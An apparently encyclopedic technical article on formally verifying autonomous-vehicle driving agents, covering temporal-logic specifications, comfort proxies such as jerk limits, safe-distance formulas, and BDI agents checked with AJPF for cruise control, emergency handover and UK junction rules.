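# Formal verification of decision-making in autonomous vehicles with human-factor objectives

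## Driving agents, human-factor objectives and formal verification

Formal verification of decision-making in autonomous vehicles uses mathematical proof to check the software that decides when a vehicle should overtake, yield, brake or hand control back to a person. The component that makes these decisions is called the driving agent, and it bases them on the information it treats as true about the road. Testing looks for failures in a finite number of situations, whereas formal verification proves that every behaviour of a program, or of a model of the program, meets a specification. A specification is a precise statement of the required behaviour, usually written as a logical formula.

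Some requirements for a car, such as never exceeding the speed limit, are fairly easy to write as formulas. Others are human-factor objectives, which depend on the state, perception or expectations of people in and around the car. For example, passengers should not feel uneasy, a driver who may have to take over should be paying attention, and a pedestrian at the kerb should be able to tell what the car is about to do. Software cannot measure unease directly, so engineers choose a measurable proxy for it and prove something about the proxy. The value of the proof then depends on its assumptions and on how closely the proxy matches the person's actual state.

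### Perception, decision-making and control

Most automated vehicles divide the work of driving among several programs that run in sequence. Autoware, an open-source driving platform, is a typical case. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) describes its stages. Perception turns sensor data into a model of the surroundings, including the detected objects and the car's position. Planning turns that model into a trajectory, a series of points that the car should pass at given speeds. Control converts the trajectory into a steering angle and an acceleration many times a second, and the car's measured motion feeds back into the next round.

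The decisions are made in planning, which often has two layers. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a behaviour planner that selects a manoeuvre, such as a left lane change, and a motion planner below it that computes the exact path. The driving agent is the behaviour planner. For example, when someone walks towards a crossing, perception detects a person 25 metres ahead, the driving agent chooses to yield, the motion planner computes a braking profile, and the controller applies the brakes.

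Carmakers automated much of a car's control long before they automated its decisions. Cruise control holds the speed, but the driver still judges whether to let a cyclist go first or whether the van ahead is about to pull out. A driving agent takes over that judgement, along with much that drivers supply without being told, such as tact and a sense of what others expect. Traffic law relies on drivers to supply these things. A rule requiring a "sufficient" distance works tolerably well for people, but a programmer implementing it has to choose a number.

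Decisions are also easier to verify formally than the other stages. Control involves continuous quantities with infinitely many values, while a driving agent typically chooses from a short list of manoeuvres based on yes-or-no facts, such as whether the lane is free or the light is red. Some researchers write the agent as a BDI agent, a program with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, so that they can also check the reasons for its choices. However, a proof about decisions alone does not protect against perception errors, so a verified agent will still drive on if the perception system mistakes an occupied road for an empty one.

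### Aims that concern people

It helps to sort human-factor objectives by the person concerned, because each person calls for different evidence.

Occupants want comfort, and they need a level of trust that matches what the car can do. Trust is hard to measure. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) distinguishes reported trust from the intention to delegate, actual use and an understanding of the system's limits. A high questionnaire rating measures only reported trust. Feng cites passengers who negotiated with a vehicle and rated it favourably, but also tried to get round its refusal to speed.

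In conditional automation, the driver may read or watch a film while the car drives, but must be able to resume control, which engineers call a takeover. The human-factor objectives are the driver's attention and readiness. In Feng's example, a car nearing roadworks prompts its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and answers, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the scene or merely complied, and may be willing to take over but not able to. Looking at the road, understanding the scene, intending to act and being able to steer develop at different rates, so even the driver's first touch of the wheel is an incomplete sign of readiness. The prompt also changes the behaviour that the car then measures. Researchers commonly resort to measuring timing. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review from 2025, covers takeover time,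 time budget and takeover performance, which are roughly how long the driver needs, how long the situation allows, and how well the driver then drives.

Other road users have not consented to how the car drives, and most cannot communicate with it. They benefit when it is courteous and predictable. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024) note in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* that a car that keeps replanning its route may behave inconsistently and confuse the people around it. The number of plan changes per minute could therefore serve as a proxy for unpredictability. For courtesy, one might measure how hard the car behind has to brake after a merge. Both measures are plausible, but neither captures whether the person in the other car felt pushed aside.

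Comfort is the clearest example of how an aim becomes a formula, because its proxy has a long history. The aim is that passengers should not feel discomfort. The usual proxy is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, measured in metres per second cubed (m/s³). Jerk is zero during steady braking and high when braking starts suddenly. The formula limits jerk to a value that someone must choose.

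Jerk limits for passenger comfort vary between papers. *Development of a Connected and Automated Vehicle Longitudinal Control Model* (2020) treats jerk of up to 1 m/s³ in either direction as comfortable and up to 2 m/s³ as acceptable. *Impact analysis of cooperative perception on the performance of automated driving*, a simulation study of roundabouts, uses 1 m/s³ and limits acceleration to 2 m/s². *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Autonomous Driving Based on Cooperative Vehicle Infrastructure System* recommends no more than 2.94 m/s³. *Safety Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles Integrating Passenger Physiological States by fNIRS*, which feeds measurements of passengers' brain activity into the car's decisions, compares average rather than peak jerk, though an average can hide a single violent jolt.

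It is also doubtful whether a limit on jerk is a good proxy for comfort. In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (2023), De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues exposed 23 people in a moving-base simulator to short pulses of motion, with peak accelerations from 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerks from 0.5 to 15 m/s³, and compared their ratings with existing models of discomfort. The standard vibration model fitted the data poorly, and the models that agreed reasonably well emphasise acceleration. The team's own statistical models combine acceleration, jerk and direction, so a limit on jerk alone leaves out part of what people feel. It also leaves out fear. *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes on-road rides in San Francisco in which discomfort came both from sharp braking and from perceived danger outside, such as a car too close in front. A vehicle can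 therefore satisfy a jerk limit and still frighten its passengers by smoothly approaching too close to the car ahead. The San Francisco study had only two participants over ten rides, so it shows that the effect exists but provides little evidence of its size.

### Methods of verification

Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 on robots and vehicles. Model checking appeared in 130 of them, run-time checks in 24 and theorem proving in 18, and 31 papers combined several methods. The methods differ in what an engineer must supply and what the result depends on.

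In model checking, a tool takes a formula and a program, or a model with a finite number of states, and searches every state that the program can reach. It reports either that the formula holds throughout or a counterexample, which is a concrete sequence of events that ends in a violation. The counterexample is often the most useful result for an engineer. For a driving agent, the search covers every combination of reports that perception might deliver. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs, and twenty yes-or-no inputs already allow 1,048,576 at a single step. The result applies only to the model, so if the engineers left out an input or assumed that two reports never arrive together, the search did not cover those cases.

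Probabilistic model checking usually takes as input a Markov decision process, a model in which each state offers one or more actions and each action leads to the next state with stated probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a small grid that tries to move east from one square, succeeding with probability 0.6 and staying put with probability 0.4. The output is a probability or an expected cost, such as the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal without entering a hazard, and the tools can also construct a strategy that achieves it. This method handles people more readily than plain model checking does, because a model can include the probability that a driver looks up in time. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) lists driver-assistance and driver-attentiveness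 systems among its uses. If the model's probabilities are inaccurate, for instance 0.6 where the true figure is 0.5, the result can be wrong even though the calculation is correct.

Theorem proving replaces the search with a logical derivation that a computer checks line by line. It requires a mathematical description of the system, the property to prove and, usually, a lot of human guidance. The resulting proof can cover infinitely many states, including continuous motion. Ishii used the proof assistant KeYmaera X on a simplified model of a car that follows waypoints, and had to describe the motion relative to the car to keep trigonometry out of the proof. One theorem shows that in every run of the model, the car stays within a set margin of its path and has the right speed if it comes close to the waypoint. The other shows only that some sequence of control actions brings the car there.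 Both theorems depend on the model's equations and starting conditions, and both concern the controller, which carries out decisions that another component has made.

Reachability analysis uses a vehicle's present state and limits on what it can do to compute a set that contains every state it could reach within a given time. Suppose a car ahead travels at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After one second it will be between 6 and 11.5 metres further on. If the automated car's plan keeps clear of that stretch, and of the corresponding stretch at every other instant, no choice by the other driver within those limits leads to a collision. Tools often use traffic rules to narrow the set, because the possible positions of other vehicles would otherwise soon fill the whole road, but this also weakens the guarantee. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks a language model's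 driving decisions in this way, guarantees freedom from collision only when other drivers' behaviour fits its assumed traffic rules and modelling assumptions, so the guarantee may not cover a driver who runs a red light.

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a specification, or the assumptions of a model, while the vehicle drives. It evaluates a formula on live data, and its verdict applies only to the current drive. A monitor is more useful when it checks the vehicle's plan rather than its past behavior. Lin and colleagues, for example, check a planned trajectory against traffic rules and repair the part that would break them. The verdict still depends on sensor data and predictions of what other road users will do.

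Monitors can also connect a proof to real software. Ishii recorded Autoware in two simulators and checked afterwards whether each stretch of driving met the conditions of the KeYmaera X model. With tolerances of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, 83.9% of stretches in the simpler simulator met every condition and reached the waypoint, compared with 77.3% in the more detailed one. No stretch met the conditions and then missed the waypoint, which is consistent with the theory. The proof did not apply to the remaining 16.1% and 22.7% of stretches, because the software had stopped meeting the model's conditions or had never met them.

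### A pedestrian crossing in three notations

An invented case shows what such specifications look like. A car approaches a crossing without traffic lights at 8 m/s, about 29 km/h. For an ordinary stop it brakes at no more than 2 m/s². A first attempt at a rule might be "always, if the agent believes that a pedestrian is present, the car eventually stops". In temporal logic, a logic with symbols for the order of events, this reads:

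G ( B pedestrian → F stopped )

G means "always", at every moment from now on. B means "the agent believes that", and in software a belief is an entry in the agent's store of current facts. The arrow means "if, then", and F means "eventually", now or at some later moment. "Pedestrian" and "stopped" are statements that are true or false at each moment.

The formula looks sensible and is nearly worthless. A car that sweeps over the crossing in front of the pedestrian and parks at its destination twenty minutes later satisfies it, since the car did eventually stop. Nor could a runtime monitor ever report a violation, because however long the car has kept moving, it might still stop later. The repair is a deadline:

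G ( B pedestrian → F≤5 s stopped )

The bound means "within 5 seconds". Lin and colleagues write such bounds as an interval, F[a,b], in signal temporal logic, a variant of temporal logic for quantities that change over time. With the bound, a monitor can determine after five seconds whether the requirement was met, and a model checker can find a finite counterexample.

Place is still missing. A car that first registers the pedestrian from 10 metres away can roll across the crossing and come to rest beyond it, all within the deadline. The "until" operator, U, deals with this:

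G ( B pedestrian → ( ¬entered U≤5 s stopped ) )

The sign ¬ means "not", and "entered" means that the car is on the crossing. The car must stop within 5 seconds and stay off the crossing until it does. This version is too strict because if a child runs out when the car is 3 metres away, stopping in time would take a deceleration of almost 11 m/s², more than tyres normally deliver. A usable rule therefore also needs a condition on distance, and a second rule is needed for the cases that the first one excludes. All these versions also have a gap, because an agent that never believes a pedestrian is present satisfies them.

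A probability bound can take perception into account. Let the clock start when the pedestrian actually steps up to the kerb, and divide time into steps of half a second:

P≥0.99 [ F≤10 stopped ]

P≥0.99 means that the event in brackets has a probability of at least 0.99, and F≤10 means "within ten steps", or 5 seconds. If the model leaves choices open, such as whether the pedestrian hesitates, the bound must hold for every possible combination of choices. Suppose that perception detects the pedestrian with probability 0.8 at each step and that braking then takes eight steps. To stop by step ten, the car must detect the pedestrian at step one or two. The probability of that is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, so the bound fails. With one more step allowed, the probability rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.992 and the bound holds. This calculation assumes that detection at each step is independent of the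 previous steps. In fog, or behind a parked van, a pedestrian missed once is likely to be missed again, so the figure of 0.992 is no longer justified.

The passengers' comfort gives the third formula:

G[0,T] ( |j| ≤ 2 )

Here j is the jerk in m/s³, and the interval from 0 to T covers the whole braking manoeuvre. The limit applies to the absolute value of j, so it covers both the onset and the release of the brakes. Signal temporal logic also yields a margin, which Lin and colleagues call robustness. For this formula, it is the smallest value of 2 − |j| over the interval. A stop whose jerk peaks at 1.4 m/s³ scores 0.6, while one that peaks at 2.5 m/s³ scores −0.5 and so breaks the rule.

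A stricter jerk limit makes the deadline harder to meet. A car braking from 8 m/s at 2 m/s² with no limit on jerk stops in 4 seconds and 16 metres. A limit of 2 m/s³ forces the brakes to come on and off gradually, and the stop takes 5 seconds and 20 metres, just inside the deadline. With a limit of 1 m/s³ it takes 6 seconds and 24 metres, and no driving agent can satisfy both formulas. Even with no cap on deceleration, the stop would take about 5.7 seconds under that jerk limit, which still misses the deadline. Either the comfort limit or the deadline must be relaxed, and logic alone does not determine which.

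### Verification and validation

Verification establishes that a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification is the right one. A car verified against the crossing rule can still behave badly. If the pedestrian changes her mind after one second and walks away, the rule still requires a full stop, which would puzzle the driver behind. A car could also hold its speed until the last permissible moment and then brake smoothly. This would satisfy the deadline and the jerk limit but leave the pedestrian unsure for several seconds whether the car had seen her.

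Legal experts are the obvious people to validate a formalization of traffic law. Manas and colleagues describe a method that translates legal text step by step into logic and has legal experts confirm that the result captures the law's intent. Human-factor objectives have no source text to check against. Experiments with people, not theorem provers, must determine whether 2 m/s³ is a sound limit or whether a glance is a sound sign of readiness. Rerunning the verification tool may reveal a mistake in verification, but it won't reveal a validation mistake such as a badly chosen proxy.

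Developers combine the two kinds of evidence when they seek approval for a vehicle. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A formal proof can be part of that evidence if the argument also justifies the proof's assumptions and the choice of specification.

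## A driving agent checked as a program: cruise control and junction rules

The most direct way to verify a driving agent is to check the program that will run in the car. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a method for this. An engineer writes the driving agent as a BDI agent, and a model checker runs the agent's own code through every combination of inputs it might receive. The paper's driving example is a small adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but keeps its distance from the car ahead. Some of the same researchers have since applied the method to an agent that returns control to a driver in an emergency and to one that obeys UK junction rules.

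### How a Gwendolen agent selects a plan

A BDI agent acts on its beliefs and goals by following plans. In Gwendolen, the programming language that Dennis and colleagues used, each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is an event, such as gaining a belief, losing one or adopting a goal. The guard lists the conditions under which the plan applies, and the body lists the steps to carry out. One plan of the cruise control reads, slightly simplified:

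−safe : { ¬B driver_brakes, ¬B safe } ← brake

The minus sign marks the loss of a belief, so the trigger occurs when the agent stops believing that its distance is safe. The agent then brakes if it does not believe that the driver is already braking.

The whole single-lane agent consists of seven such plans and one initial goal, to drive at the speed limit.

| Trigger | Guard | Body |
|---|---|---|
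| The agent has the goal of driving at the limit | It believes it can accelerate | Accelerate, wait, check again |
| The agent has the goal of driving at the limit | It does not believe it can accelerate | Wait until it can |
| It comes to believe it is at the limit | It believes it can accelerate | Maintain speed |
| It stops believing it is at the limit | It does not currently have the goal | Adopt the goal again |
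| It stops believing its distance is safe | The driver is not braking | Brake |
| The driver presses the accelerator | The distance is safe and the driver is not braking | Accelerate |
| The driver presses the brake | None | Brake |

The agent derives the belief "can accelerate" from its other beliefs. The belief holds if the agent believes that its distance is safe and does not believe that the driver is pressing either pedal.

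The last two plans determine how much authority the driver has. The brake pedal always works, but the accelerator works only if the agent believes the distance is safe. Some drivers would object to that, and an engineer could change it by editing one guard. A practical advantage of BDI agents is that this kind of decision about people is in one readable line, so non-programmers can argue about it.

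### Trying every combination of perceptions

The model checker is AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder). It extends Java PathFinder, which checks Java programs by running them on a virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and try a different path. Gwendolen's interpreter is a Java program, so AJPF can execute an agent in the same way and inspect its beliefs, goals and actions as it runs.

Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, gives a toy example of an agent with two plans. It stops if it believes there is an obstacle, and it follows a path if it believes there is one. The property to check is that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. There are four cases, because perception can report an obstacle, a path, both or neither. If the path plan has the higher priority, the property holds in three cases but fails when perception reports both, because the agent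 follows the path instead of trying to stop. Dennis writes that the method typically finds mistakes like this, where several things happen at once and the priorities are wrong.

The cruise control has four true-or-false inputs, which can occur in 16 combinations: the distance is safe, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. Each time the agent acts, a stand-in for the outside world picks one of the 16 at random, and AJPF tries them all. Three actions in a row allow 4,096 sequences of inputs, although many of these lead to states that the checker has visited before. The stand-in contains no physics, so the car can be at the speed limit with a safe gap in one step, then have an unsafe gap and no longer be at the limit in the next.

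An engineer lists the inputs by reading the code of the abstraction engine, which turns sensor readings into beliefs. For example, a measured gap of 83.2 metres either produces the belief "safe" or produces no belief. Dennis and colleagues also assume that reasoning takes no time, so the inputs change only when the agent acts. This keeps the search smaller but ignores anything that happens while the agent is deciding.

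The best evidence that such a search is worthwhile comes from another of their examples, a satellite controller. Its programmers had not written it with verification in mind, and they had already tested it in simulation and on a hardware test rig. Model checking still found cases that the program did not handle, such as a thruster being reported as broken again after a repair, and the team added plans for them. A check with no thruster failures covered 33 states in 10 seconds, but one in which any of three thrusters could fail covered 16,609 states and took an hour and 19 minutes. AJPF is slow because it executes the real program at every step, and Dennis and colleagues call this slowness the most urgent problem with the method.

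### Safety relative to beliefs

A conventional safety property concerns the world. In the notation of the crossing example, where G means "always" and B means "the agent believes that", it would read:

G ¬bad

Dennis and colleagues check this instead:

G B ¬bad

They paraphrase it as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but the formula is slightly stricter. The difference matters in fog, when an agent may have no belief about whether the road is clear. Such an agent satisfies the paraphrase, since it does not believe that anything is wrong, but it fails the formula, which requires a positive belief that all is well.

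Verifying a property about the agent's beliefs is much easier than proving that nothing bad ever happens. To prove the latter, an engineer has to model the road, the tyres and the other drivers, and the proof depends on many assumptions buried in the model's code. A property about beliefs needs none of this, because the agent has a finite set of choices and AJPF can go through them. It also fits the way people judge drivers. After a collision, a court may ask what a reasonable driver would have done given what she could see. Dennis and colleagues similarly ask whether the agent ever deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe.

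However, the guarantee concerns only decisions, so anyone who wants a statement about the road must add further premises. For the cruise control, the argument has this form, with A standing for an action that the agent has just taken:

G ( A accelerate → B safe )

G ( B safe → safe )

therefore G ( A accelerate → safe )

Dennis and colleagues report that AJPF proves the first line for their agent. The second line is an assumption about the sensors and the calculation that produces the belief. The third follows by elementary logic. This layout makes the assumption explicit, so an approval authority can ask for evidence of it. Later studies of platooning and car parks deal with wrong perceptions and timing in more detail.

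### The link to a proof about motion

Dennis and colleagues took their definition of "safe" from a 2011 proof by Sarah Loos, André Platzer and Ligia Nistor, who used the theorem prover KeYmaera, the predecessor of the tool that Ishii applied to Autoware. In the simplest version, a leader and a follower share a lane. The leader may choose any acceleration within its physical limits. The follower may always brake, may choose any acceleration if its distance is safe, and may remain stationary if it has stopped. Both cars then move according to the ordinary equations of motion for at most a fixed reaction time before the follower chooses again. Loos and colleagues proved that the follower never hits the leader and extended the result to any number of cars and lanes.

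Their proof covers every controller that keeps to these options, however it chooses among them. The agent chooses with the goal of reaching the speed limit, and it defers to its driver within bounds. A second version also follows the Highway Code on motorways, so it keeps to the left lane and overtakes on the right. AJPF confirmed that this version changes lane in either direction only if it believes that the move is safe. Separating the agent's choices from the proof about motion is useful for human-factor objectives. An engineer could add plans for courtesy, such as letting another car merge, and rerun AJPF to check that the agent still meets the old constraint, without redoing that proof.

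The property "if it accelerates, it believes the distance is safe" requires less than Loos and colleagues' rule. The rule requires a follower without a safe distance to brake, while the property only forbids accelerating, so an agent that held a steady speed behind a slowing lorry would satisfy it. Dennis later checked that once the car has believed that it is safe, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. This property sets no deadline, which was also the problem with the first attempt at the crossing rule. It also applies only after the car has believed that it is safe. Dennis needed this condition because the agent brakes only when it loses that belief. An agent that starts out too close to the car ahead never had the belief, so it does not brake.

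### How far apart is safe?

The best-known formula for a safe distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. It assumes a bad but physically possible sequence of events. The front car brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car accelerates throughout its response time before braking at a rate it can guarantee. The minimum gap is:

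d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b is the minimum braking it will then apply, and B is the front car's maximum braking. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. The condition of Loos and colleagues also compares where the two cars would stop.

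Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 metres before braking and 120.1 metres while braking, and the front car needs 56.25 metres to stop. The minimum gap is therefore about 79 metres, or 2.6 seconds at 30 m/s.

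Suppose the designers promise passengers that the car will never brake harder than 2 m/s², the limit for an ordinary stop in the crossing example. The rear car's braking distance doubles to 240.25 metres, and the minimum gap grows to about 199 metres. The car takes more than six seconds to cover that distance, and on a busy motorway other cars would soon move into the gap. Each one would leave the agent with less than its safe distance and force it to brake again, so a limit meant to spare passengers discomfort could lead to constant braking.

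A limit on jerk has a similar effect. If the car may brake at 4 m/s² but must build up to it at no more than 2 m/s³, the brakes take two seconds to reach full strength. The car then travels about 30 metres further before stopping, which raises the minimum gap from 79 to about 109 metres.

The sensible solution is to brake gently in ordinary traffic and keep harder braking for emergencies. The safe distance then depends on the harder rate, 4 m/s², and comfort becomes an aim for ordinary stops, which are the great majority. But the agent must then distinguish the two kinds of stop. The cruise control of Dennis and colleagues has a single "brake" action, so the control system below it chooses how hard to brake, and the AJPF proof does not cover that choice.

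The verification assumes that the belief "safe" is correct, so it would not catch an error in this formula. If a programmer forgot the first term, the distance covered at the original speed during the response time, the calculated gap would drop from 79 to 64 metres, which is too short if the front car brakes at 8 m/s². AJPF would still report that the agent accelerates only when it believes it is safe, even though that belief could be wrong.

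### Assumptions about the driver

With random inputs, AJPF also covers the case in which the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time. Checking this case may be unnecessary because people seldom press both pedals, but a faulty sensor might report that they had. Excluding the case shortens the search but adds an assumption about human behaviour.

Dennis measured the saving on the braking property. With every combination allowed, the check explored 4,906 states and took just over 32 minutes. When she assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, it explored 1,677 states and took a little over 8 minutes. The same formal description of the driver's behaviour also generated a runtime monitor for these assumptions.

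To test the monitor, Dennis and her collaborators changed the agent so that it no longer overrode a driver who accelerated too close to the car ahead. The modified agent violated the property when inputs were unrestricted but satisfied it under the assumption of a careful driver. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at will, the monitor detected the broken assumption and issued a warning.

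The experiment shows how easily a proof can come to depend on the driver behaving well. Drivers do accelerate when they should not, and a cruise control that is safe only with a careful driver fails to protect the careless drivers who need it most. The monitor makes this dependence visible but does not remove it. Dennis leaves open whether a warning should lead to logging the event, entering a fail-safe mode or handing control to a human, though in this example the human caused the problem.

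### Returning control in an emergency

An agent that hands over control has to make a stronger assumption about the driver. The idea grew out of a simulated taxi in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017). The taxi moves around a grid, collects passengers and avoids obstacles. If obstacles block every way forward and a crash is unavoidable, it hits the one that will do the least damage to the vehicle. Fernandes and colleagues used AJPF to verify that it takes a low-damage option if one exists, and otherwise a moderate one. A specification that ranks collisions by damage to the vehicle is easy to check, but few people would accept it if one of the obstacles were a cyclist.

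In *Reliable Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Alves, Dennis and colleagues (2020) dropped the attempt to choose among crashes. They note that people disagree about the right choice and that programming it in advance may be illegal in some countries, such as Germany. Their taxi instead grades emergencies as yellow, orange or red. In a yellow emergency, the taxi can avoid the obstacle, and the agent keeps control. An orange emergency is a harsh environment, such as an icy patch of road, and a red one is an obstacle the taxi cannot avoid. In orange and red emergencies, the agent returns control to the person responsible for the vehicle if it believes that person is ready. Otherwise, it sounds an alarm, then brakes in a red emergency, or slows down in an orange one and keeps driving until the person is ready.

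The team specified four properties of this behaviour for AJPF. In a red emergency without a ready driver, the agent brakes. In an orange emergency without a ready driver, it slows down. In a red or orange emergency with a ready driver, it eventually adopts the goal of returning manual control. In a yellow emergency, it eventually adopts the goal of retaining autonomous control.

All of this depends on one belief, human_controller_ready, which means that the agent believes the human is capable of controlling the vehicle and so is ready to take over. The agent receives readiness as a yes or a no, rather than working it out from evidence such as where the driver is looking or how long ago she put down her phone. The driver in Feng's roadworks example, who glanced up and said "I'm ready", might well have counted as ready.

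A false report that the driver is ready is also the most dangerous input this agent can receive. In a red emergency, the plan for an unready driver applies the brakes, while the published plan for a ready driver only starts the handover and contains no command to brake. A distracted driver who seems attentive may therefore be given a car still moving at full speed towards an obstacle the software has already classified as unavoidable. At 20 m/s, the car covers 60 metres in three seconds. The handover property does not prevent this, because it requires only that the agent "eventually" adopt the goal, not that it complete the transfer.

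Alves and colleagues offer the taxi as a very simple demonstration, and they gave it a fallback because they recognise that drivers cannot always be ready. The obvious improvement would be for the taxi to brake in every red emergency and let a driver who is ready override the brakes. AJPF could check that version just as easily, but experiments with people would be needed to find out whether drivers would manage better with it.

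### Three rules for a junction

Highway codes include many human-factor objectives as instructions, such as to watch for pedestrians or to wait for a suitable gap. *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle* (Alves, Dennis and Fisher, 2021) presents an agent built to follow three of the UK Highway Code's 14 rules on road junctions. Under Rule 170, drivers should watch out for road users, give way to pedestrians who have started to cross a road the driver is turning into, and wait for a safe gap before entering. Rule 171 requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign. Rule 172 requires them to give way to traffic on the main road at a give-way sign or broken white lines.

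The researchers first wrote the rules in temporal logic. Part of their version of rule 170 reads, in simplified form:

G ( ( watch ∧ ¬crossing ∧ gap ) → ( ( gap ∧ ¬crossing ) U enter ) )

Under the formula, if the car is watching, nobody is crossing and there is a safe gap, then the gap must last and the crossing must stay empty until the car enters. If a pedestrian steps out just after the car has checked, and the car correctly stays where it is, the formula is false because the crossing is no longer empty and the car has not entered. A better version would forbid the car to enter while someone is crossing. Alves and colleagues used their formulas as a guide for building the agent, but they verified a separate list of 30 properties.

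They checked 18 of these on a design and 12 on a program. The design is a set of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and the tool for it is the model checker UPPAAL. One automaton represents the car, one the junction, and three smaller ones the sign, the road users and the safe gap. The car approaches, watches for road users, and either waits and tries again or looks for a gap and enters. Among the properties are these:

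- The system never gets stuck in a state that it cannot leave.
- While a road user is crossing, the car has not entered the junction. This holds with one, two or three road users.
- If the junction tells the car that it may enter, the car eventually does.
- The car waits for between one and five time units, and enters after no fewer than two.

UPPAAL needed at most 0.01 seconds and about 50 megabytes for any of them. The researchers had to set the time limits themselves because the Highway Code leaves such things to common sense. They based the limits on the number of directions in which a driver has to look, and they describe them as reasonable. The verification shows that the model keeps to the limits, but not whether a cyclist waiting at the same junction would find them reasonable.

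For the program, Alves and colleagues wrote a Gwendolen agent and placed it on a grid of nine squares with three road users, one of them in a square that the car might drive into. Signs, road users and gaps appeared at random. AJPF found 703 distinct states, returned to known ones 201 times, and took between 6 and 10 seconds for each property. The figures for states are the same for all 12 properties because most of the work lies in running the agent, which does not change. One property reads, in the notation used above:

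G ( A enter → ¬B road_user )

One property requires that the car enter the junction only if it does not believe that a road user is in the square it is watching. This alone would allow a car with no information to enter, so a further property requires the car to believe that there is a safe gap and that no road user is present.

All 30 properties passed, but the agent's design suggests that this result is weaker than it sounds. When the agent perceives a stop sign, it adds "stopped" to its beliefs. No sensor confirms that the car has stopped, and none of the published plans contains a separate command to stop. A property that relies on this belief would therefore hold even if the car rolled over the line. The agent adds the same belief at a give-way sign, although rule 172 only requires drivers to give way. Stopping at every give-way sign is lawful but might surprise the driver behind.

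The first AJPF property has a different flaw. It is meant to show that an agent that has stopped at a sign goes on to apply rules 170 and 171. As printed, though, it does not begin with "always", so in standard temporal logic it applies only to the first moment of a run. At that moment, the car has not reached the junction and does not believe it has stopped. The "if" part is therefore false, which makes the whole formula true regardless of what the agent does later. The second property, on rules 170 and 172, has the same form. Such mistakes are common in formal specification, and a result of "no errors detected" does not reveal them. Engineers can catch them by deliberately breaking the agent and checking that the property fails.

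The environment is also easier than a real junction, because the random generator eventually removes any road user in the way and supplies a gap. At rush hour, a human driver who wants to turn may have to edge forward and rely on someone to let her in. An agent that waits for a perfect gap could wait for a very long time, and the model cannot capture this. Alves and colleagues also acknowledge that they model a single agent without speed, steering or collision avoidance, and that the UPPAAL and AJPF results are not formally connected.

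### Towards a digital Highway Code

The larger aim is a digital Highway Code, a version of the traffic rules that a vehicle's software can follow and an authority can check. To create one, governments could keep the existing rules and leave developers to interpret them, or they could write new rules for automated vehicles. Alves and colleagues conclude that their three rules are detailed enough to formalise but need some adaptation, mostly to make hidden time limits explicit and to merge different terms for the same thing. They do not claim that this holds for the rest of the Code. Much remains to be done even for these rules. For example, their agent is told whether there is a "safe gap" as a yes or a no. Working out that answer would require a formula like the one for safe distance, with values for how hard an approaching driver may reasonably have to brake.

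The rules also change. The UK government revised the Highway Code in January 2022, and under rule 170 drivers turning into a road should now give way to pedestrians waiting to cross it, as well as to those already crossing. Adapting the 2021 agent would take more than another line of code, because the revised rule depends on what a pedestrian intends to do. A camera can more or less detect from a person's position that she is crossing, but a person standing at the kerb may be about to step out or may be looking at her phone. The agent would therefore need a proxy for her intention.

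A BDI agent has the advantage that it can record the rule it applied and the beliefs that led it to do so. After a collision, an investigator could use this record to distinguish a perception error from a bad plan or a badly written rule. Alves and colleagues point out that, to their knowledge, a 2020 British standard on data collection in vehicle trials did not cover when and how a vehicle had used the rules of the road.

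Alves continued the work with Maike Schwammberger, whose spatial logic describes lanes and the positions of cars. In *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification of Timed Automata* (2022), they outlined a way to turn traffic rules written in such a logic into timed automata. The paper previewed planned research and did not present a working highway code.

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, recommend combining Gwendolen and AJPF for robots that inspect nuclear waste stores, because AJPF checks the code that the agent will run. They also want the agent to draw on its beliefs and plans to answer an operator's questions, such as why the robot went to one place instead of another or why it cannot go somewhere. In a car, the same ability could let the agent tell a passenger why the vehicle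 is still waiting at an apparently empty junction. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system, so they had not tested whether such answers would help people trust a robot to the right degree.

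## Platooning and a car park: adding time, probability and perception errors

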